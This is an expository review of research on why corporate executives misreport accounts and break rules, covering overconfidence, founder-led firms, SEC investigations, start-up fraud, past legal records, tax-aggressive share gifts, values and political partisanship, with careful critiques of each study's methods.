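### How a small overstatement grows

To understand how misreporting begins, Schrand and Zechman read the Securities and Exchange Commission's enforcement releases on 49 companies, issued between 1996 and 2003. They call 13 of the cases frauds because the Commission described personal gain as the main motive and made at least one executive give up the proceeds. In the other 36, the main motive was to meet a profit target in 26 cases and to keep the share price up before raising money in six. At least one executive went to jail in over 45% of the frauds, compared with 14% of the other cases.

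Schrand and Zechman argue that the 36 cases began with optimism. Accounts depend on estimates, and an optimistic executive may assume that more customers will pay than do. The first overstatement may therefore be honest, or it may be a small deliberate one that the executive expects next year's growth to cover. If the growth doesn't come, the executive has to either admit the overstatement or make a larger one.

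The size of the problem grows even if the business is stable. Suppose a company earns $10 million every year but has told investors to expect $12 million, and makes up the difference by recording some of next year's profit early. In millions of dollars:

| Year | Earned | Already reported last year | Reported | Taken from next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
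| 3 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

By the third year the company has to pull forward three times as much future profit as in the first to report the same profit. Whatever the executive believed at the start, the later misstatements are deliberate. In the 36 cases, the median misstatement grew by 18% between the first and second years and by 26% between the second and third, although few cases lasted that long.

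The 36 companies may instead have been no more optimistic than others and just had worse luck. Schrand and Zechman compared them with companies of similar size in the same industries that had faced no enforcement. The median fall in true profit during the first year was 38% at the misreporting companies and 31% at the others, not a large difference. Only 28% of the misreporting companies cut staff that year, compared with 40% of the others. This suggests that their executives expected a recovery and were not just hoping to avoid getting caught. In the frauds, by contrast, true profit collapsed in the first year, but the false reporting continued after profit had stabilized and begun to improve.

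Schrand and Zechman sorted the cases by the motives that the Commission alleged, which are not direct evidence of what anyone believed, so their results don't show that three quarters of misreporting begins in good faith. An executive who lied to meet a target for fear of losing their job would be among the 36. The enforcement records also leave out the optimists who turned out to be right. If 100 executives overstate profit slightly and 80 of them then have a good year, those 80 overstatements may disappear unnoticed. The records would contain only some of the other 20, so they can't show how often a small overstatement leads to a large one.

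### Were these executives overconfident?

The evidence from the 36 companies is mixed. Their executives received smaller bonuses than their counterparts at other companies. Some economic models predict this for moderately overconfident people, who need less incentive because they already expect their efforts to succeed. But the executives also had lower salaries, and low pay can have many other causes. They did not differ in age or gender, and they had spent less time at their companies, whereas Schrand and Zechman had expected overconfident people to have longer tenures.

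They found clearer links in two larger samples. The first had 92 computer hardware and software companies, eight of which had faced enforcement. Companies whose chief executives had higher overconfidence scores were more likely to be among the eight. But the scores came from parts of Chatterjee and Hambrick's narcissism index (relative pay and, in one version, the photograph), so we can't tell from this result which trait matters, if either does.

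The second sample covered all industries from 1989 to 2001. It had 167 companies that faced enforcement and more than 53,000 yearly observations of companies that did not. Among those with option data, the option measure classified 67% of the enforcement group and 45% of the comparison group as overconfident. The link remained after Schrand and Zechman adjusted for size, growth, profitability and pay. They found a similar link with a score based on the company's own behavior, mostly because misreporting companies invested heavily and bought other businesses. But a company that grows by acquisition has complicated accounts under any leader, and Schrand and Zechman acknowledge that they can't separate overconfidence from weak governance here. The company score and the option measure were also barely correlated, at about 0.07.

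### Shareholder lawsuits

Banerjee and colleagues studied 1,375 securities class actions, in which shareholders sue together over losses caused by false or missing information, against large US companies from 1996 to 2012. About half of the chief executives counted as overconfident under the 0.67 rule, and they ran the companies in about 65% of the suits. Before any adjustment, their companies were nearly twice as likely to be sued. After adjusting for differences such as size, sales growth and share returns, their estimated risk of a suit in a given year was about a third higher, at roughly 6% compared with 4.5%.

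Among companies that shareholders had sued, plaintiffs were about as likely to win against those with overconfident leaders as against the rest, and the main result held when Banerjee and colleagues ignored unsuccessful suits. This suggests the result isn't simply due to optimistic, talkative leaders attracting weak lawsuits.

The more serious problem is that misconduct can make a chief executive look overconfident, because false statements raise the share price and push the executive's options further into the money. Banerjee and colleagues got similar results when they measured overconfidence from what the chief executive did after the suit, and when they used the newspaper measure. These checks make it unlikely that inflated share prices explain the whole link. A comparison within the same companies over time also gave similar results, which is evidence against permanent differences between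 companies as the cause.

### Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restrain them?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the accompanying stock exchange rules required most of a company's directors to be independent, gave independent directors control of the committee that oversees the accounts, and made chief executives certify the accounts personally. Some companies already had such boards. If independent oversight restrains overconfident leaders, the risk of lawsuits should have fallen mainly at the companies that had to change theirs.

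Banerjee and colleagues compared the years before and after the Act, from 1996 to 2008. At companies that had to change to comply, an overconfident chief executive added 2.4 percentage points to an average yearly risk of around 6% before the Act, but only 0.3 points afterwards. At companies that already complied, overconfidence made no significant difference before the Act, and little changed afterwards.

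This is the best evidence in this research that a company can benefit from an optimistic leader while avoiding some of the danger. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014), an earlier study of the same reform, found that overconfident chief executives took less risk afterwards and that their companies performed better. But the companies that had to change may have differed from the others in ways besides their boards. Fewer lawsuits also don't prove that the accounts became more honest, since an executive can switch to legal ways of making them look better. Schrand and Zechman found almost no difference in board structure between their 36 misreporting companies and the matched ones, though they warn that the sample was small and the measures crude.

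Lawsuits may also teach overconfident chief executives to be more careful. Banerjee and colleagues found that overconfidence predicted a company's first suit but not its second. However, there were fewer than 200 repeat cases, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect on second suits.

### Why sincerity is weak reassurance

Suppose the head of a chemical company promises not to open a new plant until an outside inspector has approved it. An optimist, unlike a liar, intends to wait, but expects approval within a month, so the promise seems easy to keep. If the inspector then finds a fault that will take a year to fix, the optimist has to choose between breaking the promise and accepting a delay they never seriously considered. They may open one part of the plant early, sure that the repair will soon be finished, and then another part when it isn't.

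An outsider trying to predict whether the company will keep its promise may look for signs of lying, such as private remarks that contradict public ones. Overconfident chief executives will show none, because they believe what they promise. A sincere person will probably keep a promise that stays easy to keep, but sincerity is a poor guide to what happens when keeping it becomes hard. Overconfident people may also make bolder promises, because they underestimate how hard it will be to keep them. Their sincerity doesn't always protect them in court, since US judges have accepted recklessness, as well as deliberate deceit, as grounds for a securities fraud claim.

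An executive's record is better evidence than their manner. It includes how often their earlier forecasts came true and whether they admitted the first small shortfall or covered it up. The right safeguard depends on whether the executive is dishonest or too optimistic. The threat of a fine may deter a liar who thinks a fine is likely, but an optimist doesn't expect to do anything that would lead to one. Independent directors or inspectors who can check the estimates should help in both cases.

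The studies by Schrand and Zechman and by Banerjee and colleagues covered accounts and shareholder lawsuits, not pollution or workplace injuries. But something similar could happen with maintenance. A manager who postpones a repair because the machine will probably last another year faces a larger bill the next year and a stronger temptation to postpone again.

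## Are companies run by their founders more likely to break rules?

Founders usually have much of their wealth in the company's shares, and often their reputation too, so a scandal would hurt them more than a hired manager. They also tend to stay longer, so they can't count on a successor to deal with the results of skimping on maintenance. Abebe and Acharya (2022), in *Founder CEOs and corporate environmental violations*, add that founders feel attached to the company and see themselves as its stewards. All this suggests that founders would break fewer rules.

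There are also reasons to expect founder-run companies to break more rules. A founder may have chosen most of the directors and senior managers, who then find it hard to say no. Some founders hold shares with extra votes, so outside investors can't remove them. A founder who sees the company as their life's work may also be more willing to lie to save it than a manager who could find another job.

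### Founders' optimism

Founders seem to be more overconfident than professional chief executives. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared the two groups at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed US companies. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in conference calls about their results, and were more likely to publish profit forecasts that turned out too high. They also held on to more of their stock options, according to *Disposable confidence*, a summary of the study in Outlook Business. The forecasts are stronger evidence than the optimistic language because they proved wrong, whereas founders may sound optimistic simply because they have better news to report.

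*Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* describes a large survey of Chinese chief executives in which founders took more risks than hired managers, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The difference was smaller when the chief executive also chaired the board, although one would expect it to be larger if founders took risks because nobody could stop them.

Banerjee and colleagues found that companies with overconfident chief executives were about a third more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit. A study of founders and securities regulators found that founders' companies face fewer suits, the opposite of what we would expect if founders are more overconfident.

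### Secret investigations

The draft paper *Patrolling the Securities Laws* (Bai, Khurana and Wang, 2023) uses records that the US Securities and Exchange Commission does not normally publish. The Commission's enforcement staff start with a lead such as a complaint or a news report, make informal inquiries and may then open a formal investigation. Companies don't have to disclose these investigations, and being investigated isn't a finding of wrongdoing. Bai and colleagues obtained the records of closed investigations through freedom-of-information requests and matched them to S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2016, which gave 26,751 yearly observations of 2,882 companies. A founder was in charge in 31% of the observations, and 4.4% involved an investigation.

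Founder-led companies had a 0.8 percentage point higher chance of being investigated in a given year, after adjustment for differences such as size, age, share-price volatility, cash, board independence and earlier corrections to the accounts. That is 18% of the 4.4% average, hence the headline figure of "18% more likely". The Commission investigated about 50 of every 1,000 founder-led companies each year, compared with about 42 of every 1,000 others. The margin of error on the 0.8-point difference is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.4 points.

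The same companies looked slightly better on most other measures. Their unexplained accruals were smaller by 0.3% of assets, compared with an average of about 6% of assets. Their return on assets was 0.8 percentage points higher, and their share prices were a little less volatile. Their rates of accounting enforcement releases and of corrections that reduced past profit were not significantly higher.

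Founder-run companies also faced fewer shareholder lawsuits, though the difference is probably smaller than Bai and colleagues claim. They report that having a founder in charge cuts the risk by 85%, because they read a coefficient of −0.107 as a fall of 11 percentage points from an average of 13%. On that reading, a fairly ordinary rise in share-price volatility would add 35 points to the same risk, which is hard to believe. The coefficients are more likely to be on the statistical model's own scale, in which case the risk falls from about 13% to 11%, a drop that is only weakly statistically significant.

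### Does the founder cause the investigations?

Founder-led companies may differ from others in ways the adjustments don't account for, so Bai and colleagues tried to isolate the founder's effect. One of their methods uses an instrumental variable, a feature that affects who runs the company but has no other connection with investigations. If the Commission investigates companies with that feature more often, the founder's presence must be the reason.

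Bai and colleagues tried two instruments separately. The first was whether the chief executive had founded another company earlier, and the second was how many founders the company had, since a company with more founders is more likely to have one still in charge. Both gave a significant positive effect, and they concluded that founders cause extra investigations.

Neither instrument is convincing. Someone who has founded several companies may be bolder or better known than other chief executives, and either could attract investigators. The count of founders is zero in at least three quarters of the observations. Every company has a founder, so the zeros probably mean that the data were missing, and founders are easier to identify at famous companies. The estimated effects are also implausibly large. They imply that putting a founder in charge raises a typical company's yearly chance of an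 investigation from about 4% to 18% with one instrument, and to more than 40% with the other. In the ordinary comparison, the rise was less than one percentage point.

The other method is difference-in-differences. Bai and colleagues identified founders who died or left because of illness, departures the board didn't choose, and compared their companies' chance of being investigated in the three years before and the three years after. They subtracted the change over the same period at other founder-led companies, so that a general rise or fall in investigations wouldn't affect the result. By this measure, the chance of an investigation fell by about 15 percentage points (their introduction gives 18).

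This drop is again too large. If a founder adds 0.8 points to the chance of an investigation, the founder's departure should remove about 0.8 points. Before anyone left, the chance at these companies was already about 11 points above the roughly 5% at other founder-led companies, and it then fell from about 16% to 2%. A small group with many investigations in one period will usually have fewer in the next, whoever is in charge. Some founders may also have cited illness as a polite reason for leaving a company in trouble. So the 18% is a reasonable estimate of a correlation, but the evidence that founders cause the difference is weak.

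### Hidden misconduct or extra suspicion?

More investigations and cleaner accounts could mean that the Commission is suspicious of founders for no good reason, or that founders break rules in ways the accounting measures miss. For example, accruals can reveal a company moving profit from one year to the next, but not a false claim about a product.

Bai and colleagues favor the explanation that the Commission investigates founder-run companies more often out of suspicion, or at least precaution. They found that the extra investigations were concentrated among founders who were more powerful (measured by the chief executive's share of top executives' pay), more overconfident (measured by unexercised options) or readier to take risks (measured by patents). They infer that the Commission screens companies according to what their founders are like. However, some of these effects are smaller than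 they first appear. The effect of a typical rise in the pay share was 0.6 points higher for founders than for hired chief executives, but mostly because a higher share went with fewer investigations among hired chief executives. For founders, the increase was only about 0.1 points.

Founders who drew more Google searches also drew more investigations. This could be because famous people attract more tips, and because the Commission would look negligent if it ignored a famous company that turned out to be a fraud. The causation could also run the other way, since rumors of misconduct lead people to search for someone's name.

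A better test would compare how often investigations lead to enforcement. Suppose that 42 investigations of other companies lead to 10 enforcement actions. If 50 investigations of founder-led companies also lead to 10, the extra eight found nothing and the Commission was probably too suspicious. If they lead to 12, the extra investigations led to enforcement about as often as the rest, and founders were probably breaking more rules. Bai and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to show which is true. Founder-led companies' yearly chance of an accounting enforcement release was 0.5 points higher, on an average of 1.4%. That is about a third more, but the true figure could be anything from slightly fewer releases to almost twice as many. The lack of a significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that founders' accounts are clean.

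One small piece of evidence suggests that the extra attention isn't only due to tips. A separate division of the Commission reviews every listed company's filings at least once every three years and sends a letter with questions when something is unclear. The average rate of receiving such a letter was 27%, and founder-led companies were about 2 percentage points more likely to get one. But the staff know who runs each company, and the result was only weakly significant after full adjustment.

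### Why the results disagree

Abebe and Acharya studied major environmental violations at S&P 1500 companies from 2009 to 2018. Founder-led companies were less likely to have a violation and had fewer overall, but the relationship reversed as companies aged, and older founder-led companies had more. Abebe and Acharya explain the reversal by the corporate life cycle, in which a founder can keep an eye on everything in a young company but not in an old, sprawling one. Another possibility is that founders who still run old companies are an unusual group, since they have been in charge for decades and may face directors who owe them their seats.

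For listed companies, the results so far are:

| Outcome | Study | Founder-led companies compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Secret investigations | Bai and colleagues | More |
| Unexplained accruals | Bai and colleagues | Smaller |
| Corrections that reduced past profit | Bai and colleagues | No clear difference |
| Accounting enforcement releases | Bai and colleagues | No clear difference |
| Shareholder lawsuits | Bai and colleagues | Somewhat fewer |
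| Major environmental violations | Abebe and Acharya | Fewer at young companies, more at old ones |

These studies measure different things, so one can find a positive association and another a negative one without contradicting each other. An investigation depends on what a regulator suspects, a lawsuit on what shareholders' lawyers think they can win, and a pollution penalty on what an inspector finds.

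Bai and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Dechow and colleagues that found founders more likely to misstate earnings, but that study examined companies that had faced enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the SEC was already investigating founders more often, its enforcement records would contain too many of them.

Researchers also define founders differently. Bai and colleagues count any chief executive who helped start the company as a founder, however few shares they own. They count family companies, where the founder or relatives hold more than 5% of the shares, separately, and found no significant relationship between family ownership and investigations, corrections or enforcement. A study that grouped founders with their heirs could therefore miss a real difference.

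Adjustments can also reverse the result. Bai and colleagues found that founder-led companies had less volatile shares, but Nishikawa (2020), in *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs*, found higher overall risk at founder-led companies in the same index, though lower financial risk. Founder-led companies are often young and growing fast, which makes companies volatile whoever leads them. Adjusting for age and growth allows a comparison between founders and other leaders of similar companies. An investor choosing a company may care more about the unadjusted comparison, which measures how risky founder-led companies actually are. Studies also disagree about profit. *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) cites some in which founders perform better, and others that attribute weaker performance to poor management skills or to founders extracting too much money from companies that can't easily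 remove them.

### The companies missing from the data

All of these US samples cover only listed companies. A founder-led company reaches the S&P 1500 only if it survives, sells shares to the public and keeps its founder in charge. Suppose 1,000 people start companies and 100 of them cheat. If 90 of the honest founders and four of the cheats reach the index, the share of cheats falls from 10% to about 4%, and the sample understates how often founders cheat. The sample could instead overstate it if lying helps founders raise money and grow.

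*Private Company Fraud* (Winship, 2020) explains why fraud at private companies is hard to find. US law forbids fraud in the sale of any security, whether or not it trades on an exchange. But private companies don't have to publish regular reports, and they have no public share price. They also face few class actions. In a class action against a listed company, courts can presume that all the investors relied on a market price that reflected the false statement. A private company has no such price, so each investor has to prove that they personally relied on the statement.

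In 2016 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Mary Jo White, warned Silicon Valley that the fraud rules applied there too. She compared the pressure on start-ups to reach a billion-dollar valuation with the pressure on listed companies to meet profit forecasts. Winship counted four fraud actions that the Commission brought between October 2015 and September 2019 against Silicon Valley start-ups and private companies worth at least a billion dollars, including the one against Theranos. In September 2020 the US had 238 private companies worth that much. The small number of cases could mean that fraud is rare or that nobody is looking for it.

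Employees often know about misconduct first. At Lucent Polymers, a private company that made plastic from recycled material, the technical director wrote in an internal email of "a level of dishonesty going on (which I am part of)". The company was sold twice, and the Commission did not bring its case against two former executives until 2019. Winship proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers at private companies. Pollman's *Private Company Lies* (2021) describes "extreme information asymmetry" at some of the largest private companies, meaning that insiders know far more than investors do. Many of those investors can afford to lose money, but Pollman argues that the lies also hurt other people and divert money from better ideas, and calls for more public oversight.

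### Founder control at start-ups

Legal scholars can explain why private fraud stays hidden, but they can't say whether founders commit more of it. Alexander Dyck, who helped estimate that only about a third of fraud at large listed companies comes to light, has since tried to fill that gap. For *Venture Fraud*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) searched regulators' releases, court records and news reports for fraud allegations against US start-ups backed by venture capital, which is money from specialist investors who buy shares to fund a company's growth. They found 614 cases among companies founded since 2000. In one, a bank that had agreed to buy the start-up Frank alleged that the start-up's founder had claimed about 4.25 million student users when the real number was nearer 300,000.

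Among start-ups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had faced a known fraud allegation. That is similar to the rate of detected fraud at large listed companies, and the true rate at start-ups could be higher because private companies face less scrutiny. The share of start-ups engaged in a known fraud rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. More enforcement probably doesn't explain the rise, since the rate fell over the same period at companies owned by private equity funds, which are also private.

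Comparing founders with hired chief executives would be difficult, so Dyck, Fang and colleagues compared start-ups by who controlled the board. They followed 78,852 companies from founding until a fraud began or the company closed or was sold. Companies whose founders and executives controlled the board were 88% more likely to begin a fraud than those where investors had or shared control. The link also appeared within individual companies when control changed. But known frauds were rare, beginning in about one in 1,500 yearly observations, so almost no founder-controlled company begins one in any given year.

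Some of the 88% may reflect how fraud comes to light. Investors who control the board can quietly dismiss a dishonest founder, while those who don't may have to sue. To reduce this problem, the researchers adjusted for size and valuation and included suits that courts had dismissed, often for procedural reasons. They also looked separately at newly listed companies, which all face sharply more scrutiny. Among these, companies backed by venture capital were 54% more likely than others to face a class action within two years. This suggests weak oversight before listing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of founders.

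A founder's age, sex and education did not predict fraud once the researchers accounted for who controlled the company. Founding the company alone and having founded one before had only weak effects. Variables describing control and investors predicted fraud 5.6 times as well as the founder variables. But the study did not measure personality, so it shows only that a founder's résumé predicts little. It also left out bribery, personal misconduct and labor violations such as unpaid wages and unsafe workplaces. Government inspectors do visit private companies, so researchers could in principle match inspection records to founders.

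The study also bears on the argument that founders behave well to protect their reputations. Dyck, Fang and colleagues matched founders accused of fraud with similar founders who had never been accused, and found no difference in how many new venture-backed companies the two groups went on to start. Some of the accused may have been innocent, and investors may have known it. But if investors seldom hold an accusation of fraud against a founder, concern for reputation restrains founders less than it seems to.

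## Do an executive's past conduct, values and politics predict company violations?

Age, sex and education did not predict which start-up founders would face fraud allegations, but public records contain much more information about an executive than a résumé does. In the United States, they can cover convictions, speeding tickets, home and boat ownership, gifts of shares and political donations. Some researchers use these records instead of trying to measure personality. They rely on behavioral consistency, the idea in psychology that a person tends to behave similarly in different situations, so someone who ignores one set of rules is more likely to ignore another.

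The "fraud triangle" in US auditing standards has three parts: a pressure or reward, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets the person justify the act. Boards, pay and accounting controls mostly affect the pressure and the opportunity. Researchers can look for the attitude in an executive's past conduct. Using convictions also avoids some of the problems with measuring narcissism, such as relying on an annual report photograph that the executive may not have chosen. But researchers still have to guess what the record means, since two people can get speeding tickets for different reasons.

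### Speeding tickets and expensive cars

In the draft paper *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2011) compared 110 companies from the Securities and Exchange Commission's fraud cases with 110 similar companies that had no such case. They checked whether the chief executives had legal records, which ranged from speeding tickets to drunk driving, drug charges and domestic violence. When the frauds began, 20% of the chief executives at the fraud companies (about 22 people) had a record, compared with 5% (five or six people) at the others.

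Careless companies might both hire people with records and commit more fraud, whoever is in charge. To deal with this, the researchers compared the chief executive with the finance chief at 75 of the fraud companies. The Commission was more likely to name the one with a record as a perpetrator. Both had the same board, auditor and pressure from investors, so the company's circumstances can't explain the difference.

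In the final version, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2015, Davidson and colleagues again conclude that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record are more likely to commit fraud. Ross (2015), in a digest of the paper, gives the sample as 109 companies whose frauds began between 1992 and 2004.

The draft reports similar results on false accounts when the researchers looked only at speeding tickets. They cite a comparable finding that the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York were related to how corrupt their home countries were.

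Even so, about 80% of the chief executives at the fraud companies had no record. Similarly, MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Bad People Rise to the Top* reports that the earlier careers of the heads of Enron, WorldCom and Tyco gave no clue to what followed. A clean record is therefore weak reassurance. The 20% and 5% figures also don't show how likely a company is to commit fraud if its chief executive has a record, because the researchers chose a sample in which half the companies had committed fraud.

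Davidson and colleagues also recorded which executives owned luxury goods, defined in the draft as boats, aircraft and cars costing more than $75,000. A later version added expensive houses. They called these owners "unfrugal" and expected them to be looser with the company's money and controls. Unfrugal executives were no more likely than others to commit fraud themselves. But Davidson and colleagues report in a 2014 summary that other insiders were more likely to commit fraud under an unfrugal chief executive, and that the company was more likely to make honest accounting errors. Both differences grew the longer the chief executive stayed.

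The way this happened resembles the slow influence through appointments that upper-echelons theory would predict. Unfrugal chief executives were more likely to appoint unfrugal finance chiefs, and during their tenure top managers' pay came to depend more on the share price and the board's monitoring weakened. Alternatively, owning luxury goods may partly reflect wealth. Chief executives who are rich because they own many company shares have more reason to want a high share price, whatever they think of frugality.

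Background checks are expensive, so the samples are small. The researchers could also see only the frauds that the Commission caught. For a check that didn't depend on investigations, they looked at how often companies just met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign of mild manipulation. This happened more often both under chief executives with records and under unfrugal ones.

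### Gifts of shares at the right price

An American who gives shares to charity can deduct their market value from taxable income and doesn't pay tax on the rise in their price. A higher price on the day of the gift means a bigger saving. Until 2023 executives could report such a gift up to 45 days after the end of the company's financial year, so they could falsely claim to have made it on the day the price was highest. That would probably be tax fraud. They could also use private information to make a real gift just before the price fell.

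Yost and Yu (2023), in *Corner-Cutters*, used this to identify executives who bend tax rules. In one of their examples, an executive at Polaris Industries reported a gift of shares in January 2016 and dated it February 26, 2015. The shares closed that day at $157.62, their highest price of the year. Their lowest close was $69.61. For someone giving 10,000 shares and paying tax at 40%, the difference between those prices is worth about $350,000.

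One such gift may be luck, so Yost and Yu looked for a pattern. They called a gift suspicious if its price was in the top 5% of those the executive could have chosen that year. About 5% of gifts would qualify by chance, but 16.5% of the 45,337 gifts in their data did. They classified an executive as "tax aggressive" if at least 30% of that person's gifts were suspicious.

Some innocent people will get this label. Someone who makes three gifts on random days has about a 14% chance that at least one will land in the top 5%, and one in three is enough for the label. Such mistakes would normally hide a difference between companies, though they could create one if companies with many generous executives also had more violations for some other reason. But Yost and Yu repeated the analysis for executives who often gave at good but not suspicious prices, between the 70th and 80th percentiles, and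 found no link with violations.

The researchers identified violations using Violation Tracker, the database Kutter used, but included state as well as federal agencies. In an average year, 15.7% of companies had a violation. The chance of a violation was 5.3 percentage points higher at companies where at least one top executive was tax aggressive, after adjusting for factors such as size, profitability and industry. That is roughly 20% a year compared with 15%, a much larger difference than the one percentage point Kutter found for managers' ability.

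Yost and Yu also report 44.3% more violations and 35.3% higher penalties, which they convert to about $678,000 a year. These figures are less reliable because Yost and Yu estimated differences in the logarithms of violations and penalties, and the percentages appear to be those differences divided by the average logarithm. A logarithm that is 35% higher doesn't mean 35% more dollars. Most of the gap in penalties probably reflects whether companies had any violation rather than how large their fines were.

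The link appeared for all six kinds of violation Yost and Yu examined, including workplace safety, pollution, employment and financial offenses. This is compatible with the weak link Kutter found between a person's financial and safety records, since a small general tendency to cut corners could slightly raise every kind of violation. Yost and Yu also found that companies with tax-aggressive executives seemed to spend less on safety and released more toxic waste for their size.

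The study's best evidence on cause comes from executives who changed jobs. In the four years before a tax-aggressive executive arrived, the company's violations followed the same trend as those of comparable companies. Violations rose after the executive arrived and fell after such executives left. Permanent differences between companies can't easily explain this pattern, but it could arise if boards that want to cut costs hire executives willing to do it.

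Yost and Yu also ran a placebo test, assigning the label to random yearly observations 1,000 times, and never got a result as strong as the real one. The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because real tenures and bad spells last for several years and the random labels did not. The study partly addresses this by allowing for repeated observations of the same company in its margins of error.

A measure like this can stop predicting violations when reporting rules change. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies whose executives seemed to have backdated stock option grants had more violations. After the Act required quick reporting of grants, Yost and Yu found no significant link. That rule didn't cover gifts of shares, but since April 2023 executives have had to report those within two business days too. Anyone using gifts to judge an executive now has to rely mostly on older ones.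 When Yost and Yu used only past gifts to predict later violations, the link remained about as strong.

### Close to home

Outside scrutiny seems to restrain tax-aggressive executives. The extra violations were about 64% lower at companies where large investment institutions owned an unusually high share. They were lower by a similar amount at companies headquartered in counties with strong community ties, and by 77% in states with strong trade unions.

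Zicheng Lei, Raghavendra Rau and two colleagues studied a related kind of local pressure in 2025. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, they collected the birthplaces of 1,595 chief executives at 1,268 US companies between 1992 and 2018. Those who worked within 100 miles of their birthplace had significantly less financial misconduct on four measures: unexplained accruals, accounting fraud, opportunistic insider trading and financial offenses in Violation Tracker. The same was true of finance chiefs.

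The researchers' explanation is that neighbors know more about a local leader and pay more attention, so misconduct has worse consequences for that person. The difference was larger where more of the investors were local, where people were more religious, and where the chief executive had worked longer in the home state. If neighbors watch more closely, they should also catch a larger share of misconduct, so the true difference could be larger than the recorded one. But a community that depends on a local employer might be reluctant to report misconduct. Birthplace isn't a trait, and if the explanation is right, the same person might behave worse at a company far from home.

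### What leaders value

Psychologists define a trait as a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a value as a goal that someone considers worth pursuing, such as wealth or other people's welfare. In *Enhancing and Transcending the Self*, Pichler, Chu and Nadkarni ask how executives who commit fraud can claim to have kept to their values. Kenneth Lay insisted after Enron's collapse that he had always put his integrity first. Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom said he had "a 1,000 percent clear conscience".

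Pichler and colleagues suggest that such people may be sincere. Someone who believes power and achievement are good can feel justified in pursuing them, even at others' expense. Such a person also notices the benefits of reporting a false figure more readily than the harm, which may fall on shareholders the executive will never meet. The researchers call this set of values self-enhancement. They call concern for other people's welfare self-transcendence, and one person can hold both sets of values strongly.

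To measure these values, they gathered about 15,000 words from each chief executive's letters to shareholders, interviews, press releases and conference calls over the three years before a fraud began. Software then counted uses of 165 words and phrases that a panel had linked to self-enhancement, such as "prestige", "boss" and "call the shots", and 173 linked to self-transcendence, such as "trust", "moral" and "duty". The sample consisted of 112 companies that the Commission had pursued for fraud between 1998 and 2012 and 112 similar companies.

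A chief executive who used self-enhancing words one standard deviation more than average had about twice the odds of fraud, while one who used self-transcending words one standard deviation more than average had about a quarter of the odds. If the typical company had a 2% chance of being caught in a fraud, the chance would be about 4% under the first executive and 0.5% under the second. The link between self-enhancing words and fraud was stronger at companies where more of the shareholders' formal proposals demanded better returns.

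Those are very large effects for a count of words. "Force" is on the self-enhancement list, but a chief executive who says it may be talking about the sales force. Other people also help write shareholder letters and press releases. Random errors like these should weaken the result, so its strength is surprising. With only 224 companies, an effect has to look large to be statistically significant, so the estimates that reach significance are often too high.

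To check the result more directly, Pichler and colleagues gave 227 managers a standard questionnaire about values. A week later, they asked the managers to imagine running a small listed company that had closed a large sale a few days into the new year. The managers then said whether they would consider reporting the sale in the previous quarter. Those who valued self-enhancement more were more willing to do so, although this result barely reached the usual threshold for significance. Those who valued self-transcendence more were less willing. The researchers adjusted for narcissism and overconfidence, which suggests that values have some predictive power beyond those traits. But the managers faced no legal risk in answering, and saying they might consider a false date does not show that they would sign false accounts.

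### Strong political loyalties

Researchers often classify chief executives' politics from their donations. *The Politics of CEOs*, for example, counts a chief executive as Republican or Democratic if at least two-thirds of their donations go to that party. By this measure, 57% of the chief executives it studied were Republicans and 19% were Democrats.

Fewer and Tarakci (2025), in *CEO Political Partisanship and Corporate Misconduct*, argue that misconduct is related to how partisan a chief executive is, regardless of which side they favor. They studied the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies from 2010 to 2018. According to Radical Compliance's *Does Partisanship Breed Misconduct?* (2024), they measured partisanship by political donations and counted government penalties of $5,000 or more as misconduct. Companies under the most partisan chief executives were nearly 50% more likely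 to engage in misconduct than those under less partisan ones, whether the leader was liberal or conservative.

Their explanation is that strong partisans tend to see themselves and their organizations as morally superior, which makes it easier to excuse a breach and overlook the people it harms. As evidence, they counted how often chief executives used words like "I", "me", "noble" and "righteous" on earnings calls. The pronouns are weak evidence, since Carey and colleagues found that people's use of them was almost unrelated to narcissism.

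Donations may also reflect the company's situation. Suppose environmental regulators penalize a pipeline company more than most, and one party promises to weaken those regulators. The company's chief executive then has a business reason to give heavily to that party. A researcher would find a correlation between partisan leadership and misconduct, although the trouble with regulators came before the donations.

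The effect of a chief executive's politics is also hard to separate from that of the other managers' politics. Research published by the Cato Institute (2023) found that executives who share a party are 34% more likely to work at the same company. If the whole team shares a party, fewer people may object to a bad decision, and that uniformity may matter more than the chief executive's own party loyalty.

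Politics can also affect executives' judgment more subtly. Smith School of Business' *Why Partisan CEOs Wear Rose Coloured Glasses* describes a study in which chief executives who shared the US president's party published more optimistic profit forecasts than those who did not. Here too, the effect depended on whether their party matched the president's, not on which party it was, so the same person might be too optimistic under one president and not under the next.

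### How conduct compares with personality

Court records and donations are facts that researchers can look up and agree on, unlike a psychologist's impression of an interview, but they are still indirect measures of character. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* lists legal infractions and luxury goods, along with signature size and pronouns, as indirect ways of studying a company's culture. Past conduct is probably most informative when it resembles the violation being predicted. Putting a false date on a gift to save tax is a lot like putting a false date on a sale, while owning a boat has little in common with either. Inferring values from word counts has most of the same problems as the narcissism index.

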